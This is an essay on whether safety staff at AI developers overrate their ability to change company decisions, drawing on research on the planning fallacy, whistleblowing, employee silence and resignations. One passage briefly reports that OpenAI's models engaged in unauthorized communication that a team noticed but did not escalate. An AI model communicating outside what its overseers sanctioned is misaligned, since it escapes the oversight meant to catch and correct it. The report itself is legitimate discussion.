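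Schroeder and colleagues found that people claimed a smaller share of the work if they first estimated what their colleagues had contributed, or even just listed their colleagues' names. But Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that the members who had contributed most were less satisfied and less keen to work with the group again after considering everyone else's work.

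A person's share of the work is also different from her counterfactual influence. Suppose a developer will postpone a launch if at least six of its ten safety staff object. If all ten object, the launch would still have been postponed if any one of them had stayed silent, so each person's counterfactual influence is zero. If exactly six object, each can truthfully claim 100% counterfactual influence, because the launch would have gone ahead without her objection, and the six claims add up to 600%.

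If people's claimed shares of the work add up to more than 100%, at least one of them is wrong, but the total doesn't show whose work changed the outcome. Suppose an insider did a tenth of the work on a successful campaign. The campaign might have failed without her, or it might have gone just as well. If she claims 14% of the credit, she overstates her share by four points, but it would probably be a bigger mistake to treat any such share as a measure of what would have happened without her.

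### What employees say about their influence

Ashoka's *The Potential of Employees for Corporate Sustainability* describes a 2024 survey of 8,613 employees of for-profit companies with more than 1,000 staff, in 31 countries. Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs, conducted the survey with GlobeScan, an advisory firm. GlobeScan reports that 82% believed they could help improve their organization's impact on society and the environment.

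Ashoka reports that 74% of the same employees saw a gap between what their company said about its social and environmental responsibility and what it did. Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom (2026) note in *No job title required* that fewer than a quarter did business-critical work on these issues.

GlobeScan and Ashoka take the 82% as a sign of wasted potential, because they think employees could do a lot of good if companies gave them more authority and support. A sceptic could read the same figure as widespread overestimation. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, because it did not measure what these employees had changed. The belief that one "can help" is also modest, since persuading the canteen to waste less food would be enough to make it true. And employees named too little decision-making power as an obstacle, so at least some of them knew that being willing to help was not enough.

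### Control over one's own work and over the company

A safety researcher at an AI developer usually has a good deal of control over how carefully she tests a model and what she writes in her report. She has far less control over whether the company releases the model. If Gino and colleagues are right, she will tend to underrate her control over the testing and the report, and overrate her control over the release.

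The two errors could cancel out in her overall opinion of the job and still lead her to spend her time badly. Suppose she has 85% control over whether a test gets done properly and 5% control over a launch date. With the weights used above and a prior expectation of 50%, she would estimate these at 71% and 23%. She would think she had about three times as much control over the test as over the launch, when she really has 17 times as much. She might then give up days of testing to argue about the launch. That could still be worth doing if the launch matters enough, but she would get less influence for her time than she expects.

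This extrapolates from studies of people clicking a mouse, who could try repeatedly and see the results. A researcher gets similar feedback from her experiments, so she may judge her control over them quite well. She gets much less feedback from company decisions, which are few and have many causes, so she would have to rely more on what she expected when she joined. The overestimate is therefore probably the harder of the two errors to correct.

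The experiments also leave out the possibility that a person's efforts backfire. A mouse click could at worst have no effect, but an insider can make things worse, for instance if her clumsy objection makes executives stop inviting the safety team to meetings. If she believes she has a little positive influence, she is wrong about the direction of her influence as well as its size.

Feeling in control is also comforting, which may make the belief harder to give up. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment on patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can set off intense anxiety. Some had a dial they believed could reduce the gas. The dial did nothing, but those patients panicked less. An employee who thinks her company may be building something catastrophic could easily take similar comfort from a seat in the meeting where people discuss the launch, whether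 or not it gives her any influence.

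## Why do plans for changing an organization look too promising?

An insider who wants to change her company might plan to do good work, earn people's trust and speak up when an important decision comes. Such plans are vulnerable to the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will go better or faster than similar projects have gone.

### The inside view and the outside view

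Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that became a paper in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after many earlier projects have run late. Wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but people often make the same mistake even when they are penalized for it.

Kahneman and Tversky thought plans look too promising mainly because of how people make forecasts. Someone can imagine the steps of her own plan and estimate how long they should take, which psychologists now call the inside view. Or she can use the outside view and ask how long similar projects usually take.

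The inside view goes wrong because when a plan has many possible problems, at least one is likely to happen, even if each is unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual storms. If a project faces ten independent risks of 5% each, there is a 40% chance that at least one happens. People who know this may add some slack to their forecast, but usually too little, because they start from the original figure and stay close to it.

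Knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem unique and makes the outside view seem irrelevant. Most insiders who hope to reform their company are in this position. An AI developer may also really be unusual, which would make it hard to choose organizations to compare it with.

### What happened to the thesis students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada when they would hand in their final-year thesis. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they predicted. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date.

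The forecasts had some value, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later. But nearly all the large errors were in the same direction.

A thesis is an unfamiliar task, so Buehler and colleagues also asked students about ordinary jobs such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The students were 74% sure, on average, that they would finish their schoolwork by the date they gave, but 37% did. They were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check.

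In another study, students thought aloud while they made a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about problems that might arise, and 1% about problems they had run into before.

When the researchers asked, most students could remember finishing something late. But they were more likely to blame temporary causes specific to that project when the lateness was their own than when it was a friend's. An insider whose objections changed nothing at her last company could likewise blame one stubborn manager and expect better of a company where he doesn't work. Even if she is right about him, the new company may have a manager like him.

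Reminding people of their past was not enough to correct their forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment. Of those who only made a forecast, 29% finished by the time they predicted. Of those who first recalled how earlier assignments had gone, 38% did. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. In this group, 60% finished by the predicted time, and the forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average. Individual forecasts were no more accurate, though, because some students were now too pessimistic.

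Other people were less optimistic than the students. Observers who read about a student's plans, past record or both predicted that the student would take 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with one of the 41 students. Observers who saw only the plan were also far more likely than the student who wrote it to think of things that could go wrong.

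An insider's sceptical friends probably see obstacles she has missed, but they may also be too gloomy. The observers overestimated the students' completion times by more than the students underestimated them. The students' past records were a poor guide here, because they finished this assignment much earlier than they said they usually did.

### How general is the error?

*Backward planning* lists many personal, academic and work tasks in which later studies have found the same optimism. But researchers disagree about whether people mostly underestimate or overestimate how long things take, according to *Self-regulation of time*. The answer seems to depend partly on the size of the task. Fradera (2011) explains in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* that people underestimate the time large tasks need and overestimate it for small ones.

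Fradera also describes Norwegian experiments in which researchers asked people how much work they would finish in a fixed period, instead of how long a fixed amount would take. The bias reversed, and people were more pessimistic about long periods than short ones. An insider who asks herself "How much can I change in five years?" is also asking about the amount of work in a fixed period, so she might be less optimistic than the thesis students.

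The cause is also disputed. According to *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, people may underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. If so, an insider who carefully reviews her earlier attempts to change an employer could still be misled, because she may remember them as easier than they were.

Surgeons can be too optimistic about how long an operation will take, even though they do similar work over and over. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) collected forecasts from nine surgeons for 759 operations. The surgeons did not underestimate their operating time, but they underestimated the total time in the room by 17%. Total room time presumably depends more on other people, so a safety researcher might likewise forecast her own tests better than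 her company's decisions.

Discussing the plan with colleagues may not help. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who made forecasts as a group thought more about their own and their teammates' skills, which made them more optimistic. Friends who join a developer together to reform it could easily make each other more optimistic in the same way.

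### Roads, dams and railways

The largest body of evidence on failed plans comes from construction. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and found that costs were on average 39% higher than forecast. According to *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research* (2013), nine out of ten large projects went over budget, and planners had not improved in 70 years.

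An insider's influence is more like a project's benefits than its costs, and the evidence that planners overestimate benefits is much weaker than the evidence that they underestimate costs. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) widens the term "planning fallacy" to include overestimated benefits, but Flyvbjerg and Bester found that benefits fell short of forecasts by only 6% on average. Most of the projects behind that average were roads, whose benefits came within 4% of the forecast. Railways, however, attracted 34% fewer passengers than planners expected.

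The true record may be worse, because badly run projects are less likely to release their figures. But some of the error is deliberate rather than psychological. Some planners understate a project's cost to get it approved, which an insider making a private forecast has no reason to do.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also mention that governments build the projects that look best on paper, which will include many whose benefits somebody has overestimated by honest mistake. The same kind of selection applies to careers. Suppose an insider is choosing among three jobs and would actually change two decisions in any of them. Her guesses are right on average but noisy, so she expects to change one decision in the first job, two in the second and three in the third. She takes the third job, where her guess is too high. Even someone with no inflated view of herself is likely to choose a job in which she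 has overestimated her influence.

### Six steps to changing a decision

A plan to change a company's course is especially easy to overrate because several steps all have to succeed. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974, quoted on the blog Farnam Street) explains that people anchor on how likely each step is and do not adjust far enough downwards, so they overestimate the chance that every step succeeds.

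Take an employee who hopes to stop her company from making a serious mistake, with invented numbers. There is a 70% chance that a decisive issue arises, and a 60% chance that she learns of it in time. If she does, there is a 50% chance that she speaks, then a 40% chance that her objection reaches someone who can make the decision, and a 30% chance that the decision changes. Finally, there is a 50% chance that it would not have changed without her. Her chance of making the difference is

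*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.013*

or about 1.3%.

If she rates every step at 80% instead, she gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which is twenty times as high. None of these estimates seems reckless on its own. Inflating each of the original numbers by a fifth, so that 50% becomes 60%, would roughly triple the original result, and forgetting the last step would double it.

### Is the chain too pessimistic?

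Multiplying steps like this can also make a likely event look nearly impossible, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes. Before the 2016 American election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Arbital notes that after Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the later probabilities should be higher. Arbital grants that Silver's low starting estimate may still have been reasonable.

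The employee's steps are connected in the same way. Suppose she is equally likely to have joined a company that welcomes objections or one that does not. The average of the table's last two columns equals the first column in every row except the bottom one.

| Step | Average | Receptive company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive issue arises | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| She learns of it in time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
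| She speaks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| She reaches a decision-maker | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The decision changes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It would not have changed without her | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All six | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% |

Her real chance is now halfway between 3.5% and 0.06%, or about 1.8%, so multiplying the averages gave too low an answer. Her chance would have risen to 3% if the probability of the last step had stayed at 0.5 in both companies. But a company that listens to her would probably have listened to somebody else, which reduces the gain considerably.

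The chain also assumes that there is only one route to influence. In reality she might persuade a colleague who has the chief executive's ear, or produce a test result so alarming that nobody needs persuading. And she may get more than one chance. If she gets ten, each independent of the others and each with a 1.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12*

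or about 12%. That is a respectable chance of changing a major decision, and could justify a career if the decision mattered enough. It is still far from what the optimistic employee expects. With 26% each time, she would be 95% sure of succeeding at least once.

Ten chances at the same company are not really independent, because the same executives make the decisions. Ten chances would give her about a 30% probability of at least one success in the receptive company and less than 1% in the closed one. She would learn more by finding out which sort of company she works for than by refining her estimate of any one step.

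Adding up chances can mislead as badly as multiplying steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many ways something could happen, slightly overrates each of them and concludes that it is almost certain. Ten decisive issues is a lot for one career, and an employee who counts every disagreement as decisive will get too high a total.

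### Waiting for seniority

Some insiders plan to say little at first, win promotion, and use their influence later. The case for this is reasonable, because senior people hear about more decisions and can speak directly to whoever makes them, and a junior employee who objects to everything may never be promoted.

But the plan has no deadline, and deadlines strongly affected when Buehler's students finished. For the one-hour computer assignment, students with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with a two-week deadline after 9.1 days. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2008) treats the tendency to leave most of the work to the end as part of the planning fallacy.

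An insider who plans to change the organization "when I am senior" can always wait for one more promotion. A team leader can wait until she is a director, and a director can wait until she reports to the chief executive. Each delay seems sensible because the next post really would give her more influence. An insider who never set a date can also keep believing that her plan is on track, unlike a thesis student who set one and eventually finds out that she has missed it.

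Waiting also adds steps to the chain. Suppose she has a 30% chance of reaching a senior post and, if she does, a 70% chance of still being willing to risk it over a safety issue. Her chance of both is 21%, so seniority would have to make her almost five times as effective on each issue to compensate. It might, but she also has to count the decisions that go ahead unopposed while she waits. If she believes the most dangerous decisions are only a few years away, she may not become senior in time to influence them.

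### From deadlines to influence

These studies measured time, money and how many people used a finished road or railway. None tested employees' predictions of how much they would change their employer's decisions, so applying the planning fallacy to an insider's influence is an inference.

The comparison is plausible because an insider imagining her future influence is doing much the same thing as a student imagining a finished thesis, and her plan has more steps that depend on other people. But the students had written many essays before and ignored how those had gone, whereas an insider may never have tried to change a company's course and so may have no past attempts to learn from. Forecasts for roads were also fairly accurate, which is another reason not to assume that her error is large.

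A direct test would have to start before people knew the outcome. Researchers could ask new employees at several developers to write down how many decisions they expected to change within two years, what would count as a change, and how sure they were. Colleagues could make the same forecasts about them. Two years later, judges who had not seen the forecasts would go through company records and interview the people who had made the decisions. The study would have to include employees who had left, since those who stayed may be the ones who succeeded in changing decisions.

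That would show whether the decisions changed, but not whether they would have changed anyway. To find out, a company could randomly choose which of several equally qualified employees attended each launch review, and researchers could compare the results. Developers make too few major decisions to study those alone, so the researchers would probably also have to study smaller ones, such as whether to run an extra test before a release. But executives may give way far more readily on an extra test than on the release itself.

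## Do insiders speak up or leave when they expected to?

The employee in the six-step example gave herself a 50% chance of speaking up once she knew about a serious problem. Anyone who plans to raise the alarm one day, or to resign if the company goes too far, relies on a similar prediction of their own courage, often years before having to act on it. In experiments, such predictions are far too optimistic. Surveys of real employees show a smaller gap between what people predict and what they do, though they measure it less well.

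### Who would report an unethical experiment?

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To Defy or Not to Defy*, gave 149 students in Amsterdam a reason to disobey. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. Now he wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. (The Rome story was invented.)

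He asked the student to write a message persuading the friends she had named to take part, and hinted that she might get paid work later. He left her alone for three minutes to think, then took her to a second room with a computer. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and not mention any bad effects. The room also had a mailbox and some forms from the university's research committee, so that she could report him anonymously. He then left her alone for seven minutes.

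The researchers described all this in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do, and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

Even the 9.4% figure somewhat overstates the students' resistance, because nine of the 14 who reported the experimenter had already written the message he asked for. In all, 123 of the 149 students (83%) wrote it, and only five both refused and reported him.

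The students who obeyed scored about the same on six personality traits, including honesty, as those who refused or reported, so an insider's unusual honesty may not protect her as she might hope. Bocchiaro and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to rule out a difference.

The stakes were low for these students, who were dealing with one man and one request and could stop without penalty or complain anonymously. An insider who objects to a launch has more to lose, which should make her less likely to speak up. But she may have weeks to think and colleagues to consult, while the students had ten minutes.

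Some of the gap may also come from students who never thought of reporting. The people making predictions read about the mailbox in a description of the experiment, while the students in the room had to notice it and realize what it was for. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that many who refused felt they had done their duty and stopped looking for anything else to do.

Something similar can happen at a company. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed unauthorized communication by its models in late May 2026 but nobody escalated its significance. The letter does not explain why. The team may have been afraid to speak up or may not have realized how much it mattered.

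People make the same kind of mistake about their generosity. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked Cornell students whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. The students predicted, on average, that 56% of their peers would buy at least one, while 83% said they would do so themselves. Only 43% did. They overestimated everyone's generosity, but their own by much more. In further studies, people used information about how others had behaved to improve their predictions of others, but were reluctant to use it to predict themselves.

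An insider could therefore estimate how many of her colleagues would speak up in her position, and apply that estimate to herself. This would have made the Amsterdam students' predictions more accurate, but still far off, since they expected 19% of others to obey and 77% did. She would do better to find out what employees have done when they faced a similar choice.

### How often do employees report wrongdoing?

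A much larger survey is more encouraging. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed replies from 42,020 US federal employees, 3,770 of whom had seen direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Of these witnesses, 1,764 (47%) told someone who could act on it, 1,312 reported it to nobody, and most of the rest told only friends, relatives or co-workers.

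That is five times the reporting rate in Amsterdam. But the employees were describing their own behaviour, and people may prefer to remember that they spoke up. Most cases involved waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. Most who reported kept the matter inside their agency, and fewer than 10% of the witnesses went to an outside body such as the police, Congress or the press.

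So 47% might be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an insider would tell a manager about clear wrongdoing. It is probably too high for the situations that AI safety staff worry about most, because releasing a dangerous model may be legal. Dungan and colleagues found that employees were less likely to report a problem if they worried that it wasn't serious enough or that they couldn't prove it. People usually can't prove that a model will cause a catastrophe before it does, so an insider who would rather stay quiet can nearly always give the lack of proof as an excuse.

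Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared real and imagined decisions about reporting fraud or corruption, using a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The comparison included 233 employees who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company and said whether they had reported it. Another 935 had not suspected any, so they imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To put both groups on the same scale, Oelrich scored a real report as 5 and real silence as 1. The average was 2.70 for the real cases and 3.35 for the imagined ones.

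The first average can be turned back into the share who reported:

*(2.70 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) ≈ 0.42*

About 42% of those with a real case reported it, which is close to the American figure. The second figure, 3.35, can't be converted in the same way because "rather likely" is not a probability. But it is only slightly above "undecided", so these employees were far less confident in themselves than the students who read about the Rome experiment. Working adults may be more realistic about the consequences of reporting.

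Insiders still seem to misjudge how fear will affect them. In Oelrich's main analysis, fear of retaliation weighed four times as heavily in real decisions as in imagined ones, though in one of his checks the difference was too small to be clear. In Dungan and colleagues' survey, by contrast, federal employees who feared reprisals said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing, but fear did not predict who had actually reported it. The two surveys asked about fear differently, and neither establishes how much fear matters.

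Neither study compared people's predictions with what the same people later did. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, know of no study that questioned employees before anyone knew which of them would become whistleblowers. They also point out that the older evidence is thin. The standard review, a 2005 meta-analysis, found that intending to report and actually reporting do not always have the same predictors, but each of its main findings about actual reporting rests on two to six studies. We can be fairly sure that people overestimate their courage in some situations, but we don't know how much a typical employee overestimates hers.

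### Why do employees stay silent?

Many of the concerns an insider might want to raise are about ordinary problems, such as a test that seems too short or a deadline that seems too tight, rather than wrongdoing. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about such concerns, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Most often they were afraid of looking like a complainer or troublemaker and damaging relationships they valued. Some thought speaking up would make no difference, and others feared punishment or didn't want to get a colleague into trouble.

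Later reviews, such as Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), emphasize that employees first consider whether speaking up is safe and whether it will do any good. Overestimating one's influence could therefore help, because an insider who thinks she can change a decision has a reason to object to it, while a colleague with a more accurate view may not bother. But after a few failures she may decide that objecting is hopeless and go quiet, while staying in the job she took in order to speak up.

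Employees also follow unwritten rules about speaking up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that people believe they should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution, embarrass the boss in public or go over the boss's head. People can learn these rules long before they meet their current boss, so a friendly manager may not be enough to get them to speak up. The rule about data and solutions is especially awkward for safety staff, who may need to raise a danger before anyone has measured it or knows how to fix it.

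Whether employees speak up also depends on their loyalties. In the federal survey, the odds that an employee had reported wrongdoing were 1.32 times as high for each additional point of concern for people outside the organization, measured on a five-point scale. The odds were lower among employees who worried more about harming their organization or their relationships with co-workers.

At an AI developer, the desire to protect the company can be hard to tell apart from concern for everyone else. An employee who believes that her company is more responsible than its competitors may think that embarrassing it could help a more reckless one.

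### The effectiveness trap

Sometimes people stay silent deliberately. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966. His 1968 Atlantic article, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described how officials who doubted the war let one decision pass to keep their influence over the next. He called this the "effectiveness trap" and had seen both ambitious young men and senior ones with secure reputations fall into it. Even open dissent could become routine, as it did with George Ball, a senior official who argued against escalation while the war kept growing.

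An official who stays quiet now to keep her influence gains nothing unless she uses it later. Suppose an insider's objection has a 5% chance of changing today's decision but a 50% chance of getting her excluded from the next one. She thinks an objection to the next one would have a 15% chance of success. By speaking today she expects to lose

*0.5 × 15% = 7.5%*

in exchange for 5%, so she stays quiet. But this assumes that she is certain to object next time. If there is only a one in five chance that she will, she loses

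*0.5 × 0.2 × 15% = 1.5%*

and she should speak today. When the next decision comes, there will probably be another one after it that seems even more important, and she can make the same calculation again. If she overestimates her future courage, she will also overestimate what she gains by staying quiet.

Sometimes it is better to wait, since a safety researcher who lets a minor product change go may get a better hearing when she objects to a dangerous one. Thomson described what he had seen but did not count how many officials later used the influence they had saved. An insider can at least check her own record. If she has held back many times and never risked anything by objecting, she has little reason to expect that she will act differently next time.

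Promotion may not make an insider more likely to speak up. Oelrich found that senior employees were no more likely than junior ones to report fraud or corruption, in either real or hypothetical cases.

### Why people leave too late

An insider who gives up on persuading her company can still leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice." He argued that loyalty makes members slower to leave. This delay can be useful, because otherwise the people who care most about quality might go first and nobody would be left to complain. Complaints also carry more weight when the person making them might leave.

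When an organization's actions affect everyone, leaving it doesn't let people escape the effects. Someone who buys a bad car can switch to another make, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war. If he thinks the government's policy would get even worse without him, he has a reason to stay, and this reason seems stronger the more dangerous the policy becomes. Hirschman saw that people could therefore find it hardest to leave just when the organization was doing the most harm.

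The same is true at an AI developer, since quitting makes a safety researcher no safer from a catastrophe. If her company grows more reckless each year, she may feel that it needs her more than ever. But her reason for staying is only as strong as the difference she makes to its behaviour, and its growing recklessness is some evidence that she isn't restraining it.

Money can make leaving even harder, though some people leave early anyway. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he would have had to stay six months to keep any of his shares.

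People who leave may not speak up either. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, accepted a cash payment and signed an agreement that stopped him from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. He later wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. Anthropic released him from the agreement after a public discussion of such agreements.

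### How views drift

All of these forecasts depend on the insider still recognizing the problem when it comes. She might decide on joining that she will resign if the company starts racing its rivals. Three years later, when it is racing them, she may have come to think that racing is the responsible thing to do. She would then stay because she no longer sees anything to object to, not because she has lost her nerve.

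Shaya Zarkesh thinks something like this happened to him. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (November 2026) traces the problem to a belief many people would find reasonable, that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. This belief creates an altruistic case for keeping the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding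 it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push ahead.

He also thinks this gave people at the company a reason to think badly of its competitors. The more they trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be to justify trying to beat it. People who see themselves as altruists also find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. His colleagues were intelligent, meant well and shared many of his biases, so those biases were hard to spot. He had begun to doubt the company while he still worked there, but says he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning (reasoning towards conclusions he wanted) until he left.

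Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic employees. He praises its safety research, its work on regulation, and some recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. This praise makes his letter more believable than an attack would be. But he mainly judges the company's effect on the world rather than his own effect on the company, so the letter is better evidence that insiders can overrate their employer than that they overrate themselves.

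Carlsmith had considered this danger a year earlier, before he started at Anthropic. He had already published many of his views on AI, so he could check his later views against them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him. But he would not rule out learning something that moved him closer to his new colleagues' views, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust conclusions he had not yet reached.

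He has a point, since insiders see things that outsiders don't. Someone who decides in advance to dismiss whatever she comes to believe at work can't learn from working there. But an insider should consider how likely she would have been to reach her conclusions even if they were false.

Suppose that before joining, an insider thinks it equally likely that her company does more good than harm and that it does more harm than good. If it does more good, 80% of employees will approve of it after two years. If it does more harm, 60% will approve of it anyway, because of their pay and the people around them. (Both figures are made up.) If she approves of it after two years, the probability that it does more good is

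*(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%*

She may feel quite sure by then, but her approval has only raised the probability from 50% to 57%. If she disapproves, it falls to 33%, a much larger change, because she has reached that view despite the pressure to approve.

By this reasoning, the doubts Zarkesh developed while still at Anthropic should count for more than the firmer convictions he formed afterwards. In the three months after he left, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and he was surprised by how much his views shifted. Outsiders influence one another too, so he may have lost some biases by leaving but picked up others from the people he talked to.

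His letter shows that a thoughtful insider can come to believe he was deceiving himself, but not that he was right or how many of his former colleagues are deceiving themselves too. People who publish such letters are also unrepresentative, because those who leave happily have less reason to write one, and those who stay may have considered the same doubts and rejected them for good reasons. Agreements like Nanda's bias the public record in the opposite direction by keeping some critics quiet.

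Some insiders notice such things before they leave, and some say so publicly while still employed. PC Gamer, in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, quotes the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He wrote that throughout his time there he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including "within myself". When Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

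## How often have insiders changed other organizations?

An insider who speaks up or resigns may still change nothing. In the six-step example, the insider had a 30% chance of changing the decision once she reached someone who could make it, and a 50% chance that it would not have changed without her. Both numbers were guesses, and base rates from people who tried the same thing elsewhere would be better. Researchers have gathered relevant figures on company hotlines, bank risk managers, government officials and shareholders, though none is a close match for the staff of an AI developer.

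### What a base rate needs

Calculating a base rate requires counting all the attempts, including the failures. Suppose 200 employees of comparable companies each try to stop a decision, and 20 of the decisions change. Journalists and historians cover 15 of the successes, because they are inspiring, and 15 of the failures, because a disaster followed. Someone who reads all 30 accounts will think insiders succeed half the time, when the true rate is 10%.

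In a typical unpublished case, an engineer objects, her manager says no, nothing terrible happens, and nobody writes it down. But some successes also go unrecorded. A manager may agree to a change in an informal conversation, or executives may drop an idea before proposing it because they know the safety team would oppose it. So the published cases could make insiders look less effective than they are, although unrecorded failures probably outnumber unrecorded successes.

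People who resign in protest are especially likely to leave an account, while officials who object, lose and carry on working have less reason to publish one. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counts more than a hundred US federal officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration, and many of them explained why in letters or newspaper articles. The British diplomat Alexandra Hall Hall handled Brexit at the embassy in Washington until she resigned in December 2019, and she described her decision in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021).

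A base rate also needs a definition of success, preferably one chosen before anyone looks at the cases. A company might cancel a product, postpone it for a week or add a warning to the manual. If all three count, the success rate will be much higher than if only cancellation counts.

Finally, somebody has to judge which decisions would have changed anyway. If ten of the 20 changed decisions would have changed without the employee's objection, because of cost or a threatened lawsuit, her colleagues' real success rate was 5%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an objection, so even well-documented cases are hard to judge.

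In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, also opposed the order but carried it out because he feared that another resignation would cripple the Justice Department. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, credits the two resignations with helping to force Nixon to hand over his secret tapes, and credits Bork with keeping the investigation alive and appointing a new prosecutor. Both claims may be right, but we can't know how the investigation would have gone if Bork had resigned too.

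### What 409 articles found

The broadest review of insiders who try to change their employers is *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges*, by Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024). It covers "insider social change agents", people who push an organization to act on social or environmental problems outside its core business. Some do this as a formal sustainability job, and others do it on top of their normal work. The review's sample contains 409 articles, according to the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*.

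The articles come from five streams of research. In employee activism, staff organize to put pressure on their employer. "Issue selling" is persuading senior managers to pay attention to a problem. "Tempered radicals" are committed both to their organization and to a cause that conflicts with its culture, so they push for change carefully. "Micro-corporate social responsibility" is what individual employees contribute to a company's social programmes. "Social intrapreneurs" build new products or ventures with a social purpose inside an existing company.

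Heucher and colleagues found that these studies had mostly recorded small victories that stayed inside one organization. The University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within* (2024) describes one exception, in which activists in Minneapolis–St. Paul campaigned in the mid-1990s for employers to give benefits to the partners of gay and lesbian staff. The campaign spread across 24 organizations, and each group learned from earlier attempts elsewhere. But extending an existing benefit to more people is probably much easier for a company to accept than giving up its main product.

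Neither the review's abstract nor the university summaries give a success rate. It would be hard to calculate one from this literature because researchers studying how insiders bring about change have good reason to choose insiders who succeeded. The successes may also matter less than they seem to. The Erb Institute notes that 95% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have publicly committed to positive social change, but that most corporate action has been symbolic and peripheral.

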